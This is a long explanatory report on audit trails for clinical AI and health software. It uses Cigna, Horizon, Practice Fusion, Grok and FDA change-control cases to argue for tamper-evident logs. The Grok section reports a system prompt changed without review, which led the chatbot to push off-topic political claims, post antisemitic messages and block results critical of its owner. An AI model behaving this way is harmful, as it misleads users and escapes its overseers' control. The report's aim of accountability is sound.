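In the United States, the duty to keep these logs comes from the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. According to *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*, the requirement was meant to protect privacy, and researchers only later began using the logs to study how doctors work. The rule requires organisations to have a way to "record and examine activity" in systems that hold patient data, and to give each user a unique identifier. It doesn't specify which fields an entry needs, and it doesn't require hashes or anything else that would let an outsider detect a changed entry.

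Under ISO 27789, an international standard for health-record audit trails first published in 2013, a record system should write an entry whenever someone reads, creates, updates or archives patient information. Each entry identifies at least the user, the patient, the type of action and the time. It links to the clinical content without repeating it, so a log may show that a doctor changed a note at 06:40 but not the note's earlier text. To see that text, an investigator needs the earlier versions from the record system.

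FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data, has two relevant formats. An AuditEvent records who did what, when, on which system, to which record, and whether it succeeded. A Provenance record describes where a piece of information came from. For a note that an AI system drafted and a doctor signed, it can name the software and the doctor in separate roles, list the sources, and carry a digital signature. An AuditEvent can hold a start and end time, which would suit recording how long a screen was viewed, but neither format has a standard field for whether a doctor followed a recommendation. According to FHIR's documentation, servers should refuse changes to stored AuditEvents, but the format doesn't chain entries together, so a hospital would have to add the hash chain or Merkle tree itself.

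Even a simple log can expose false notes. Harold Shipman, a British family doctor convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients, had added backdated entries to patients' computer records to make their deaths look natural. His software also stored the real time of each entry, and police recovered those times from the computer. The same comparison works in a malpractice suit. In the sepsis case, a note dated 02:25 but typed at 06:40 would stand out. Such a note isn't necessarily dishonest, because doctors often write up an emergency once it is over, but an honest doctor would record both the time of the events and the time of writing.

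### How well the logs match real activity

Researchers check these logs by having observers follow staff and write down when each step happens. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* did this for 101 clinic visits. The log captured every step, whereas the observers recorded the physician's login in only 76 visits. The times from the two sources nearly agreed on average, but for the physician's login, the standard deviation of the differences was more than seven times the average difference. Some of that variation may be the observers' error. Errors that cancel out over a hundred visits matter little to a researcher, but they could mislead an investigator who has only one visit to examine.

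Durations are less reliable than individual timestamps because they depend on a rule for when someone has stopped working. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* reviewed 58 articles that measured active use of health records, and only 34 explained how they defined it. Studies using measures from Epic, a large record vendor, counted a user as inactive after five seconds. By such a measure, a doctor who reads a chart for a minute without touching the mouse may be recorded as active for only the first few seconds. Before anyone draws conclusions from four seconds of viewing, the hospital has to say whether that time ended when the page was closed or when the mouse last moved.

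### What to add for AI advice

An ordinary access log shows that a doctor opened a page, but an investigator judging how the doctor used AI advice also needs to know what the doctor saw and what happened next. The log should mark advice as "displayed" only if it was in the visible part of the front window, since the doctor may never have seen a score further down the page. The entry should therefore include the layout version, the scroll position, and the times when the advice appeared and disappeared.

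The software can work out much of the doctor's response by comparing the advice with the order that follows. If an assistant recommends 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram and the doctor orders 20, the doctor has edited the recommendation. When AI drafts a note, the hospital can keep both the draft and the signed version. A doctor who closes the window without doing anything hasn't necessarily accepted the advice, so the log needs a separate value for "no response".

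When a doctor overrides the system's recommendation, the audit trail should include the doctor's reason. A reason written at the time is better evidence than one written after the patient has come to harm. Most systems prompt staff for a reason only when they disagree with the software, which makes disagreement seem to need an excuse. A hospital could correct this by also asking for a reason in a random sample of cases where the doctor agreed.

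The log should also show whether the doctor had judged the case before seeing the AI's advice, because people tend to stay close to the first opinion they hear. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes how this anchoring effect came up in the Shared CAIRE project, in which British clinicians used a simulated AI tool in mock consultations with actors about starting insulin or having a caesarean section. One clinician said the tool reinforced a potentially incorrect decision. The software can hide its advice until the doctor has entered a provisional view, and a hash chain then fixes the order of the two entries. This suits a radiologist reading a scan better than a doctor on a night ward, who may have no time for an extra form. On the ward, an order for blood cultures placed before the AI's score appeared would show that the doctor had already judged the case,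 without any extra clicks.

### Four seconds at 02:20

The screen-view entry supports some claims about the doctor much better than others:

| Claim | Does the entry support it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody using the doctor's account had the page open for four seconds | Yes, if the log is intact and its timing method is known | A root held outside the hospital |
| That person was the doctor | Only if nobody else uses the account | A badge scan at the workstation |
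| The score was visible | Only if the entry includes the layout and scroll position | A saved image of that layout |
| The doctor took in the score of 0.31 | No | An order or note soon afterwards |
| The doctor knew that the threshold was now 0.40 | No | The vendor's notice and proof that staff received it |
| The doctor ruled out sepsis | No | A note written at the time |

An adult reads about four words a second, so a doctor who looks at a screen for four seconds can read a score and a short line of text, but can't review a chart. The doctor isn't necessarily careless, and may have read the chart an hour earlier or examined the patient for ten minutes after glancing at the screen. The log would not show the examination, because it covers only work done at a computer.

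The entry also can't show an override, because no alert fired at 02:14 and the doctor had no recommendation to reject. If the hospital's software classified the lack of a response as "accepted", it would record that the doctor agreed with advice that never appeared. The doctor may have taken the missing alert as a sign that the patient was safe, but it was weaker evidence of safety than it would have been nine days earlier.

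### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

A very short average viewing time over hundreds of thousands of cases has fewer innocent explanations than a single short screen view. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of how the US health insurer Cigna reviewed certain claims for payment. Its software, called PxDx, flagged claims where the diagnosis didn't match a list of approved reasons for a test or procedure. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Internal documents showed that they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total for all the doctors.

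Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds: "We literally click and submit." The 1.2 seconds per claim is therefore probably an average across a batch, and some claims may have had no individual attention at all. Each denial still carried a doctor's signature, so an audit trail that recorded signatures but not times would have shown 300,000 completed medical reviews.

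Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) wrote that PxDx is simple matching software, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna said the review happens after treatment, so it denies nobody care, and that most patients pay nothing extra when it rejects a claim. A longer statement added that Cigna automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx and that its medical directors review the mismatches. By that figure, denials are a small share of the claims. But the 1.2-second average covers only denied claims, which are the ones Cigna says its doctors review. When a congressional committee opened an inquiry in May 2023, Cigna gave ProPublica four objections to the original story, and none of them concerned the timing.

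Speed alone doesn't show that a denial was wrong. One patient, a physician, appealed Cigna's denial of a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer who read the patient's medical record found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

Patients have since sued, and the timing figure helped part of their case survive a motion to dismiss. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so this was not a finding against Cigna. The case is ongoing, and *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides filed in August, gives a trial date of 30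 November 2027.

The same order shows why it matters who holds the records. A Cigna medical officer stated that the company sends a particular letter whenever it denies a claim through PxDx, and that three of the plaintiffs had no such letter on file. The plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, so those three lost the parts of their case that depended on PxDx. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that patients suing other insurers have met the same difficulty. In the Cigna case, a signed receipt naming the software that handled each claim would have settled whether PxDx was used.

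### How uneven logs shift blame

The main objection to recording all this is that the records will be used against clinicians. A hospital can already tell to the second how long a doctor looked at a score, but it may have no comparable record of someone at the vendor entering 0.40 on a settings page. Investigators work with the evidence available, so they ask the most questions of the person with the most detailed log. Adding display times and override reasons would widen the gap between what is recorded about clinicians and what is recorded about vendors.

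The clinician then becomes Elish's "moral crumple zone", and the blame they take shields the software's makers. Even an accurate log can contribute to this. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) notes that in many Tesla collisions Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. A log of who had control at the moment of the crash would show that the driver did, even though the driver had no time to react.

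They also explain why English law makes the clinician easier to sue than the software company. A patient needs less evidence to prove a doctor's negligence than to find and prove a defect in an opaque product. The doctor's employer is liable for that negligence and can pay the damages. Software supplied without hardware may not count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and the Act applies to a product as it was when supplied, which leaves out later updates such as the sepsis threshold. The vendor's contract may also stop the clinician from recovering a share of the damages.

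Clinicians in the Shared CAIRE project expected to be liable whatever they did. Lawton and colleagues agree that this is largely how the law works now, and add that a clinician who rejects a recommendation will have to justify that decision in court if the patient comes to harm. A member of the project's public panel saw that a full record would weaken a clinician's defence: "they wouldn't have much grounds would they?" The project recommends that AI tools give clinicians information but not recommendations until the law on product liability changes. The sepsis score is such information, but that may not protect the doctor much. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, argue that a probability from an opaque model can steer a clinician much as a recommendation does. Hospitals buy such systems because they find patterns that people miss, which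 makes it hard for a doctor to tell when the system is wrong.

The British interview study *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* found more divided opinions. Of 40 clinicians, developers and administrators, 28 said clinicians should bear the main responsibility for outcomes, and 23 said developers or institutions should share it, so some evidently held both views. Staff also worried that their hospital trust's process for investigating serious incidents didn't include the AI systems' logs. An inquiry could therefore examine what the doctor saw on screen without checking the log of the software that produced the score.

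Override records can mislead because the word "override" suggests recklessness. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, used the override function on an automated medicine cabinet, took out a paralysing drug by mistake, and gave it to a patient, who died. A jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide in 2022. She admitted serious mistakes, but she had told the state nursing board that nurses at the hospital were using overrides every day at the time. Routine and reckless overrides look the same in the log, so a reviewer can tell them apart only by checking the rest of the ward's entries.

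### How equal logs can clear a clinician

Keeping less detail about clinicians would remove evidence that could help them without removing the blame, since the doctor's name is on the orders anyway. Without a record of the screen, the sepsis doctor can only recall seeing a number in plain text with no warning beside it. With that record, and a vendor log showing the change to 0.40, the doctor can show that the software would have raised an alarm nine days earlier. If the vendor lacks the hospital's signed acknowledgement of its notice, or the hospital has no record of passing the notice on, the doctor can also show that nobody can prove staff knew. PeerReview's guarantee that an honest party can rebut a false accusation likewise depends on every party keeping a log.

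Pooled records can also be evidence of a problem beyond any one clinician. An administrator in the interview study said the trust logs every AI recommendation and whether staff follow it, so that it can "investigate both the algorithm and user behavior". The trust may want to talk to a doctor who overrides a recommendation that everyone else follows, but if forty doctors override it, the model probably needs attention. In the Cigna case, the timing data came from the doctors' own work, but the patients are suing the company that designed the process.

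This reply depends on the quality of the vendor's log. Record systems already track clinicians by default, but a hospital has to negotiate for the vendor's records when it buys the software. The hospital could make the purchase conditional on a release log as detailed as its own screen-view log, and leave display timing switched off until that log exists. Equally detailed logs wouldn't change the rules that make a doctor easier to sue, but they would give the doctor, or the hospital that pays the damages, evidence to use when the vendor denies responsibility.

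### When staff work for the log

Managers can use timing data to rate staff as well as to investigate harm. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, alleges that the company tracked how fast its doctors reviewed cases and that speed affected raises and bonuses. PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, reposted a passage in which Day recalled colleagues telling her they couldn't do the cases properly in four minutes. Cigna replied that it did not use the scores to track individual doctors, Managed Healthcare Executive reports. According to Ethical Psychology (2024), Cigna also said that the dashboard was inaccurate and had caused "inadvertent confusion", and that it was "reassessing its use". If Day's account is right, the measurement pushed doctors towards the hasty reviews that an audit trail should expose.

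A hospital can make this misuse harder by putting only a commitment to the timing data in the main log and encrypting the details under a key that its safety investigators hold and its managers don't. The investigators would decrypt the details for a particular incident, and the system would log each time they did. Clinicians should be able to see their own entries and who has read them. These controls protect staff, but patient confidentiality raises separate problems.

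Staff who know that someone may judge them by the log will start clicking defensively. If short views look careless, doctors will leave windows open while they do something else. If the software requires a reason for every override, they will pick the first one on the list. Alerts make this worse. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts, and nobody can write a considered reason for each override. A hospital could ask for reasons only where the decision carries a serious risk, and treat a sudden rise in identical answers as a sign that the form isn't working.

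Shared logins do more damage, because they put the wrong person's name on a correct entry. In a 2017 survey by Ayal Hassidim and colleagues, 220 of 299 medical staff said they had used a colleague's password, despite rules like HIPAA's that give each user a separate identity. They often have practical reasons, since logging in can take longer than checking a result, and a new doctor may start work before the hospital has set up an account. If a nurse checked the sepsis score at 02:20 on a workstation where the doctor was still logged in, every hash and signature would be valid, but the log would record the four-second view under the doctor's name. Badge readers that switch users in a second or two, and accounts that work from the first day, would prevent more of these errors than another warning about passwords.

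## Recording what developers changed

A vendor's release log can match the detail of the hospital's screen-view log only if it covers every developer intervention, meaning any change by the maker or operator that alters how a deployed system behaves. The rise in the sepsis threshold from 0.30 to 0.40 is one example. Each kind of intervention needs its own entry if an outsider is to find it later:

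| Intervention | What changed | Author | Reason and approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Hashes of the old and new datasets, with the number of records added or removed | Engineer who ran the import | Why these records, and who authorised their use |
| Training | Code version, settings, dataset hash and the hash of the resulting model | Engineer who started the run | The fault it should fix, the test results, and who accepted them |
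| Weights | Hashes of the old and new model files, and when each hospital's server loaded the new one | Engineer who released it | The comparison with the old model, and the clinical safety lead who approved it |
| Prompt | The full old and new text | Person who edited it | The complaint or test behind the edit, and the second person who read it |
| Threshold | The old and new values, and the hospitals affected | Person who entered the value | Missed cases and false alarms at both values, and the clinician who accepted the trade-off |
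| Filter | The old and new rule for blocking outputs, and which past outputs it would have hidden | Person who wrote the rule | The harm it should prevent, and who checked for side effects |
| Retrieval source | The hash and edition of each document added or removed | Person who edited the library | Why the guidance changed, and the clinician who checked it |
| Emergency fix | Everything an ordinary change needs, plus an expiry time | Engineer on call | The incident number, and who reviewed the fix afterwards |
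| Remote access | Start and end of the session, every command, and every record it altered | A named individual, not a team account | The support request, and the hospital employee who let them in |

A hospital that looked only for new model files would have missed the change to 0.40, because the weights stayed the same. The reason recorded for a change is the easiest field to falsify, so it should refer to a document with its own date, such as a support request or a test report.

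Emergency fixes need a separate process because a vendor can't wait for a committee while a fault is harming patients. An engineer can act first, provided the software logs the change at once and somebody reviews it within a day or so. If permission to make emergency changes doesn't expire, staff will soon use it for ordinary ones.

### The design by Ojewale and colleagues

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) called on standards bodies to work with academia and industry on audit-trail requirements for safety-critical AI. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes what such a trail could contain for large language models. It notes that developers already use tools that record training settings and test scores, but these tools often omit who approved a change and why.

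One of their invented examples is NoteAssist, which drafts visit notes for family doctors. Some months after it is introduced, a patient safety office notices that in many cases where the doctor used it, abnormal test results were followed up late. To investigate, the office needs to know which version and prompt template were in use at each visit. In many organisations today, someone would have to piece that together from vendor documents, configuration files, tickets and emails.

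Their design has three layers, called capture, store and use. In the capture layer, small programs called emitters write an event whenever an existing tool does something relevant. Training software emits events such as `FineTuneStart`, `Evaluation` and `CheckpointSaved`. Deployment tools emit `DeploymentCompleted`, `RolloutChanged` and `ServingConfigChanged`, and monitoring tools emit `GuardrailTriggered`, `DriftDetected` and `IncidentOpened`. A change to the sepsis threshold would be recorded as `ServingConfigChanged`.

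People write three further types of event, which have the same standing as the technical ones. An `Approval` authorises a dataset, a release or a wider rollout. A `RiskWaiver` permits a departure from a normal control, for a limited time or scope. An `Attestation` is a person's statement, for example that testing is complete, and is unrelated to the hardware attestations described earlier. Each of these events records the person responsible, the rationale, the models or deployments covered, any conditions, and the supporting documents. Waivers are especially useful to an investigator. If the sepsis vendor skipped its usual test on past patients, a waiver would show who allowed it.

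Every event in the store has the same core fields: an identifier, a time, the system, the actor, the event type, the details, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, the two hashes that link it into a chain, and an optional signature. A company that won't share its raw log can publish a signed pointer to an entry, along with a few harmless fields such as a model version and a file hash. A hospital could then check that its vendor's test report is the one in the vendor's log without seeing the rest of the log.

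The use layer lets auditors recompute the hash chain, list all the events for one deployment in order, and see what changed between two approved releases. They can also export selected events as evidence, and the system can log the export. A regulated sector can add its own rules to the shared format, such as requiring an `Approval` before any `DeploymentCompleted`. A short program could then list every deployment made without the required approval.

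Ojewale and colleagues published a small Python library, `llm-audit-trail`, that implements part of this. With a couple of lines of code, a developer can add it to a training script that uses the popular Hugging Face tools. Another component logs hashes of a running service's requests and responses, and managers use a command-line tool to enter the details of approvals, waivers and attestations. All the entries go into one text file, and a checking function recomputes the chain and reports the first entry that doesn't match.

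The library shows that the parts can be connected. Ojewale and colleagues say that adding it takes modest effort, but they don't measure its overhead or report a trial with auditors. They leave studies of how developers, auditors and regulators use such trails to future work. They acknowledge that a trail can establish the order of events but not that one event caused another.

The published code uses a plain hash chain, so it protects the log only from people who can't rewrite the whole file. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can use the chain to confirm that nobody truncated the trail, but the auditor would also need a later hash from outside the log, as with any such chain. Their paper mentions signatures and outside timestamping or transparency services as stronger options. These have to be compulsory if the log's own keeper may want to falsify it.

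### From the developer's keyboard to the ward

Software passes through several stages between an engineer's computer and a hospital, and somebody can change it at any of them. Software companies have a separate protection for each stage.

Most developers keep their code in Git, a revision control system in which every saved change, or commit, includes a hash of the one before. But the author's name and the date are only text, and anyone can set them to a colleague's name or last month's date. A signed commit adds a digital signature made with the developer's key. If six engineers share that key, the signature shows only that one of the six made the change. The date still comes from the author's computer, so an outsider needs a timestamp from another source to detect backdating.

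Two-person approval blocks a change to the repository until someone other than the author has accepted it. The approval should cover the hash of the exact version reviewed, or the author could add something after the review. The rule fails if one person can log in to both the author's and the reviewer's accounts. Administrators can often switch it off, so the log should include every change to the rule. Even when the rule works, the log entry doesn't show whether the reviewer read the change before approving it.

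Reviewers read source code, but the hospital runs a program that the vendor's build server makes from it. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, discovered in 2020, intruders swapped a source file while the build was running. SolarWinds then signed the result and distributed it to as many as 18,000 customers. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source and tools gets a byte-for-byte identical program, so an independent party can repeat the build and compare hashes. The comparison would reveal a patch that an engineer made by hand to the finished program, but only if somebody outside the vendor can get the source.

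Developers can rarely reproduce a trained model in this way, because rounding differences add up over millions of training steps. Instead, the vendor can log the hashes of the training data and code and sign the finished model file. The ward's software checks the signature before loading the file. A signature shows that the file came from the holder of the key, but not that the model is safe. If the whole team can use the signing account, the signature also doesn't show who released the file. The signature covers only what is in the signed package. The sepsis vendor could sign the model and still change the threshold on a settings page, so the package has to include the thresholds, prompts and filters.

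A public release log lets outsiders see every signed package. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, records signatures in such a log. This makes it much harder for someone with a stolen key to release a package unnoticed, and witnesses can stop the vendor from showing different logs to different customers. A change that never went through the release process won't appear in the log, but the rule suggested earlier, that the ward's software refuses anything missing from the log, blocks such changes. An entry signed from a shared account doesn't name a real person, so the vendor has to issue a personal key to every engineer, preferably on a small hardware device that colleagues can't copy.

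### Horizon: the supplier's hidden access

Fujitsu supplied and ran Horizon, the accounting system that the Post Office introduced in its British branches around 2000. Subpostmasters ran the branches under contract, and the Post Office held them responsible when Horizon showed a shortfall. Around 1,000 of them were wrongfully prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

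For nearly all of that period, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Subpostmasters had little such evidence. They could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60, and had to print them on till rolls. Only Fujitsu's audit data recorded the keystrokes made in a branch, and even the Post Office had to request that data from Fujitsu, which charged for it.

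In a High Court case brought by a group of subpostmasters led by Alan Bates, Mr Justice Fraser (2019) found in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete branch data, apply fixes that might affect it, and rebuild it. He also found that Fujitsu could do each of these things without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent.

Fraser also found that bugs had caused false shortfalls many times. The Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs with lasting effects on branch accounts. Apparently until about 2017, Fujitsu lacked records of how its staff used their most powerful access rights, so it couldn't show which accounts they hadn't altered. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Final Report Volume 1* (2025) concluded that a number of employees at both companies knew that the second version of Horizon, introduced in 2010,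 sometimes showed false gains and losses.

If every remote session had been logged and a copy of the log sent to the branch, subpostmasters would have known that someone else could alter their accounts. Each branch terminal could also have signed its transactions with its own key, so an entry inserted from Fujitsu's offices would have lacked the branch's signature. Neither the log nor the signatures would have caught the bugs, because a faulty terminal would have signed its own wrong figures.

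The defence needed Fujitsu's internal records of incidents and known errors to expose the bugs. Fujitsu disclosed several thousand known-error records during the 2019 trial and well after it. If it had put a hash of each record in a log outside its control, with the branches and dates affected, a defence lawyer could have asked for the records covering a particular shortfall, and Fujitsu would have struggled to deny that they existed.

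### Practice Fusion: a prompt that a drug company paid for

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave tens of thousands of US clinicians free health-record software. Drug companies provided part of its income by paying it to create alerts for doctors. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion admitted was true, describes how one opioid manufacturer helped write an alert about pain. Another Justice Department court document names the manufacturer as Purdue Pharma.

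Practice Fusion's sales staff estimated that the alert would bring in 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue, but they kept the estimate out of the written proposal. "We'll walk the client through the ROI [return on investment]," one of them wrote. Purdue agreed to pay $959,700. The contract, which took effect in March 2016, stated that the project would follow national guidelines and wouldn't encourage doctors to prescribe Purdue's products.

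Practice Fusion made the key edit in a few days. On 29 January 2016, Purdue's director of electronic marketing proposed letting doctors tick a box for starting extended-release opioids, which release the drug slowly and carry a higher risk of overdose. On 3 February, a Practice Fusion account director, who wasn't a doctor, replied with a draft that included them as a treatment option. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain, approved the change.

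In March the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised clinicians to prefer other treatments to opioids for chronic pain and, if they did use opioids, to start with immediate-release ones. Staff at both companies read this advice while developing the alert and left it out. The finished menu listed opioids, including extended-release ones, alongside treatments such as physiotherapy, even for patients who had never taken an opioid.

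The alert ran from July 2016 to spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. Clinicians who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't, though that comparison alone doesn't show how much of the difference the alert caused. By December 2016 Practice Fusion's own data showed that patients on these drugs were the least likely to report that their pain had eased; 39% did. A Purdue lawyer considered pausing the programme, but the material Practice Fusion supplied for her company's legal review didn't explain the programme's commercial purpose.

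Practice Fusion agreed in 2020 to pay $145 million, the U.S. Department of Justice reported in *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*. The civil part of the settlement also covered allegations about 13 other sponsored alerts. The company had not disclosed its conduct even after prosecutors formally demanded documents, according to its agreement with the department.

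An approval entry would not have exposed this scheme, because a medical officer did approve the change. The log would also have needed to show who asked for the edit and who was paying for it. An entry reading "requested by Purdue's marketing department" would have alarmed any hospital or regulator who read it in February 2016. But the people involved had left their revenue estimate out of a proposal, so they would probably have left the marketing department's role out of the log too.

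A public release log would have been harder to evade. If Practice Fusion had had to publish each alert's text, trigger rules and supporting guideline, any pain specialist could have compared them in July 2016 and noticed that the alert's menu didn't match the guideline's advice. The company could still have lied about the sponsor, but a named person would have had to sign the false statement. The settlement similarly requires an independent organisation to review and approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion may use it. The company also had to publish documents about its conduct, and more than 400 went online.

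### Grok: a prompt change that skipped review

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. Before every conversation, it receives standing instructions called a system prompt. In February 2025, Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that one of xAI's founders blamed an employee who had changed the system prompt without approval.

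Somebody changed Grok's prompt again at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about other things. In a statement the next day, quoted at length in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the change unauthorised and acknowledged that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". It didn't name the person responsible or explain the motive. xAI promised further checks and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

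In July Grok posted antisemitic messages and referred to itself as "MechaHitler". xAI blamed some lines in the prompt, including one telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) looked for that line in the prompt history xAI had published and couldn't find it. xAI was updating the history by hand, and Willison argued that new prompts should appear there automatically. That month, US lawmakers wrote to xAI to ask which of the checks it promised in May it had introduced (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

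A prompt history may also show only part of the cause. Willison quotes another programmer, Ian Bicking, who doubted that a small prompt change could alter the behavior of other companies' models so much. If Bicking is right, an investigator would also need the records of how xAI trained and tested Grok.

Users discovered the May change from Grok's replies, but two measures could have exposed it sooner. If Grok's servers had accepted only prompts signed by a second person, they would have rejected the new text at 3:15 and logged the attempt. If they had also attached the current prompt's hash to each reply, anyone could have compared it with the hash of the published prompt, and the July omission would have been obvious within minutes. Both measures depend on xAI to enforce them, since it runs the servers.

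The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that, of eight companies, only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their leading models. Anthropic's published prompts are for its website and mobile apps, and it has committed to logging changes to them. They don't apply to products that other companies build on its models. A hospital whose assistant runs on another company's model should therefore make sure its contract gives it the right to see every prompt change.

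### The entry for the change to 0.40

The three cases suggest some fields that an ordinary software release note would leave out. The sepsis vendor's entry could look like this:

```
event         ServingConfigChanged
position      entry number and hash of the previous entry
change        alert threshold 0.30 -> 0.40; model file unchanged
sites         every hospital due to receive the change
author        engineer's name, role and personal signature
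requested by  person or organisation that asked, and any payment
reason        number of the complaint or support request
evidence      hash of the test report, with results at 0.30 and 0.40:
                septic patients flagged
                false alarms per day
approver      second person's name, role and personal signature
waiver        any test skipped, who allowed it, and until when
undo          how to restore 0.30, and who may do so
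```

The notice to the hospital, its signed acknowledgement, and the moment the ward's software began using 0.40 all come after this entry. Because the log is append-only, each needs its own entry that refers back to this one.

The evidence field has to cover missed patients as well as false alarms. If the model is unchanged, raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.40 can never flag more septic patients, because every score of at least 0.40 is also at least 0.30. Suppose the vendor tests both thresholds on 200 past patients who had sepsis, and 168 score at least 0.30 but only 142 score at least 0.40. The sensitivity, or share of septic patients flagged, falls from 84% to 71%, and the software sends no alert for 26 patients it would have flagged before. If the entry recorded only the fall in false alarms, the change would look like a pure improvement, so the entry needs both figures for the approver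 to sign off on the missed patients too.

### Changes that a regulator has approved in advance

In the United States, software classed as a medical device needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) unless it is exempt. The manufacturer usually must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This suits equipment that changes every few years better than AI models that developers retrain and adjust more often. In December 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make. The FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later.

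According to that guidance, a plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second gives a protocol for each change, covering the data, any retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination. The manufacturer can then release a change that follows the plan without submitting a new application. A change that falls outside the plan, or fails its tests, generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

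Suppose the sepsis vendor's plan allowed any threshold between 0.25 and 0.45, provided that sensitivity stayed at 80% or above. A threshold of 0.40 is within that range, but sensitivity would be only 71% based on the test results above, so the vendor could not use the plan to release the change. If the plan had limited false alarms but not sensitivity, the same change would have passed. The protection therefore depends heavily on which pass marks the FDA accepts.

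Under the guidance, manufacturers should also tell users what has changed, so the sepsis vendor would find it hard to justify not telling them about 0.40. But manufacturers keep the records of each change in their own quality systems, and the guidance doesn't require those records to be tamper-evident. An FDA inspector investigating a death may be reading a test report that the vendor wrote the week before the inspection. To rule that out, the vendor could log a hash of the plan on the day the FDA authorises it, and a hash of each test report before the release that relies on it. The inspector could then compare the report with the pass mark, knowing that the vendor had changed neither since logging the hashes.

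## Patient privacy and access to the records

The sepsis vendor can put hashes of its test reports in a public log without exposing any patient, but the hospital has to be less open because its entry for 02:14 concerns one person's vital signs, test results and risk of sepsis. That entry must not change, and somebody may need it as evidence years later. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation keep personal data only for as long as it needs them, and in some circumstances people can have their data erased.

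A hospital can refuse a request under the right to erasure if the law requires it to keep the record or if it needs the record for a legal claim. But every duty to keep a record eventually ends, and the hospital must then remove the entry from a log designed to make removals detectable.

### Deleting a record without breaking the log

The usual design keeps the whole readable record outside the log, not just the patient's measurements:

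1. The log stores only a commitment to the 02:14 entry, made with a long random number called a salt.
2. The software encrypts the entry and the salt with a key that it uses for nothing else, and saves the result in ordinary storage.
3. In a dispute, the hospital decrypts both for an investigator, who checks them against the log.
4. When the hospital no longer needs the record, it destroys the encrypted copy, the key and any other copy of the salt.

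The commitment stays in the log after step 4, so the proofs for all the other entries still work. It shows that an entry existed at that position, but nobody can tell what the entry contained.

Destroying a record's encryption key makes every backup copy of the record unreadable, so the hospital doesn't have to search each backup for it, which is slow. The key is only 32 bytes and can stay in one well-guarded device. However, the hospital can't prove that nobody kept a copy of the key.

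A hospital could also use deletion to hide evidence. The log therefore needs a new entry for each deletion, naming the person responsible and the rule that allowed it. If someone deleted the record for 02:14 a week after the collapse, that entry would show the date of the deletion. To prevent such a deletion, the hospital can split the key into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it, keep one, and give the others to a regulator and an independent custodian. No single holder can then destroy the key. Someone outside the hospital also needs a copy of the encrypted record, because the hospital could otherwise delete the record itself.

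### Why a plain hash is not enough

Suppose the hospital gives each patient a seven-digit number and puts an unsalted hash of it in the log. Anyone with the log can hash all ten million possible numbers and look for a match (the hash values here are invented):

```
in the log                    9c41...
guess 0000000    H(0000000) = 51d0...    no
guess 0000001    H(0000001) = e7b2...    no
...
guess 4830217    H(4830217) = 9c41...    match
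```

An attacker whose laptop computes a million hashes a second would need ten seconds to try ten million patient numbers. With a 32-byte salt, the attacker would have to try about 10^77 salts for each patient number.

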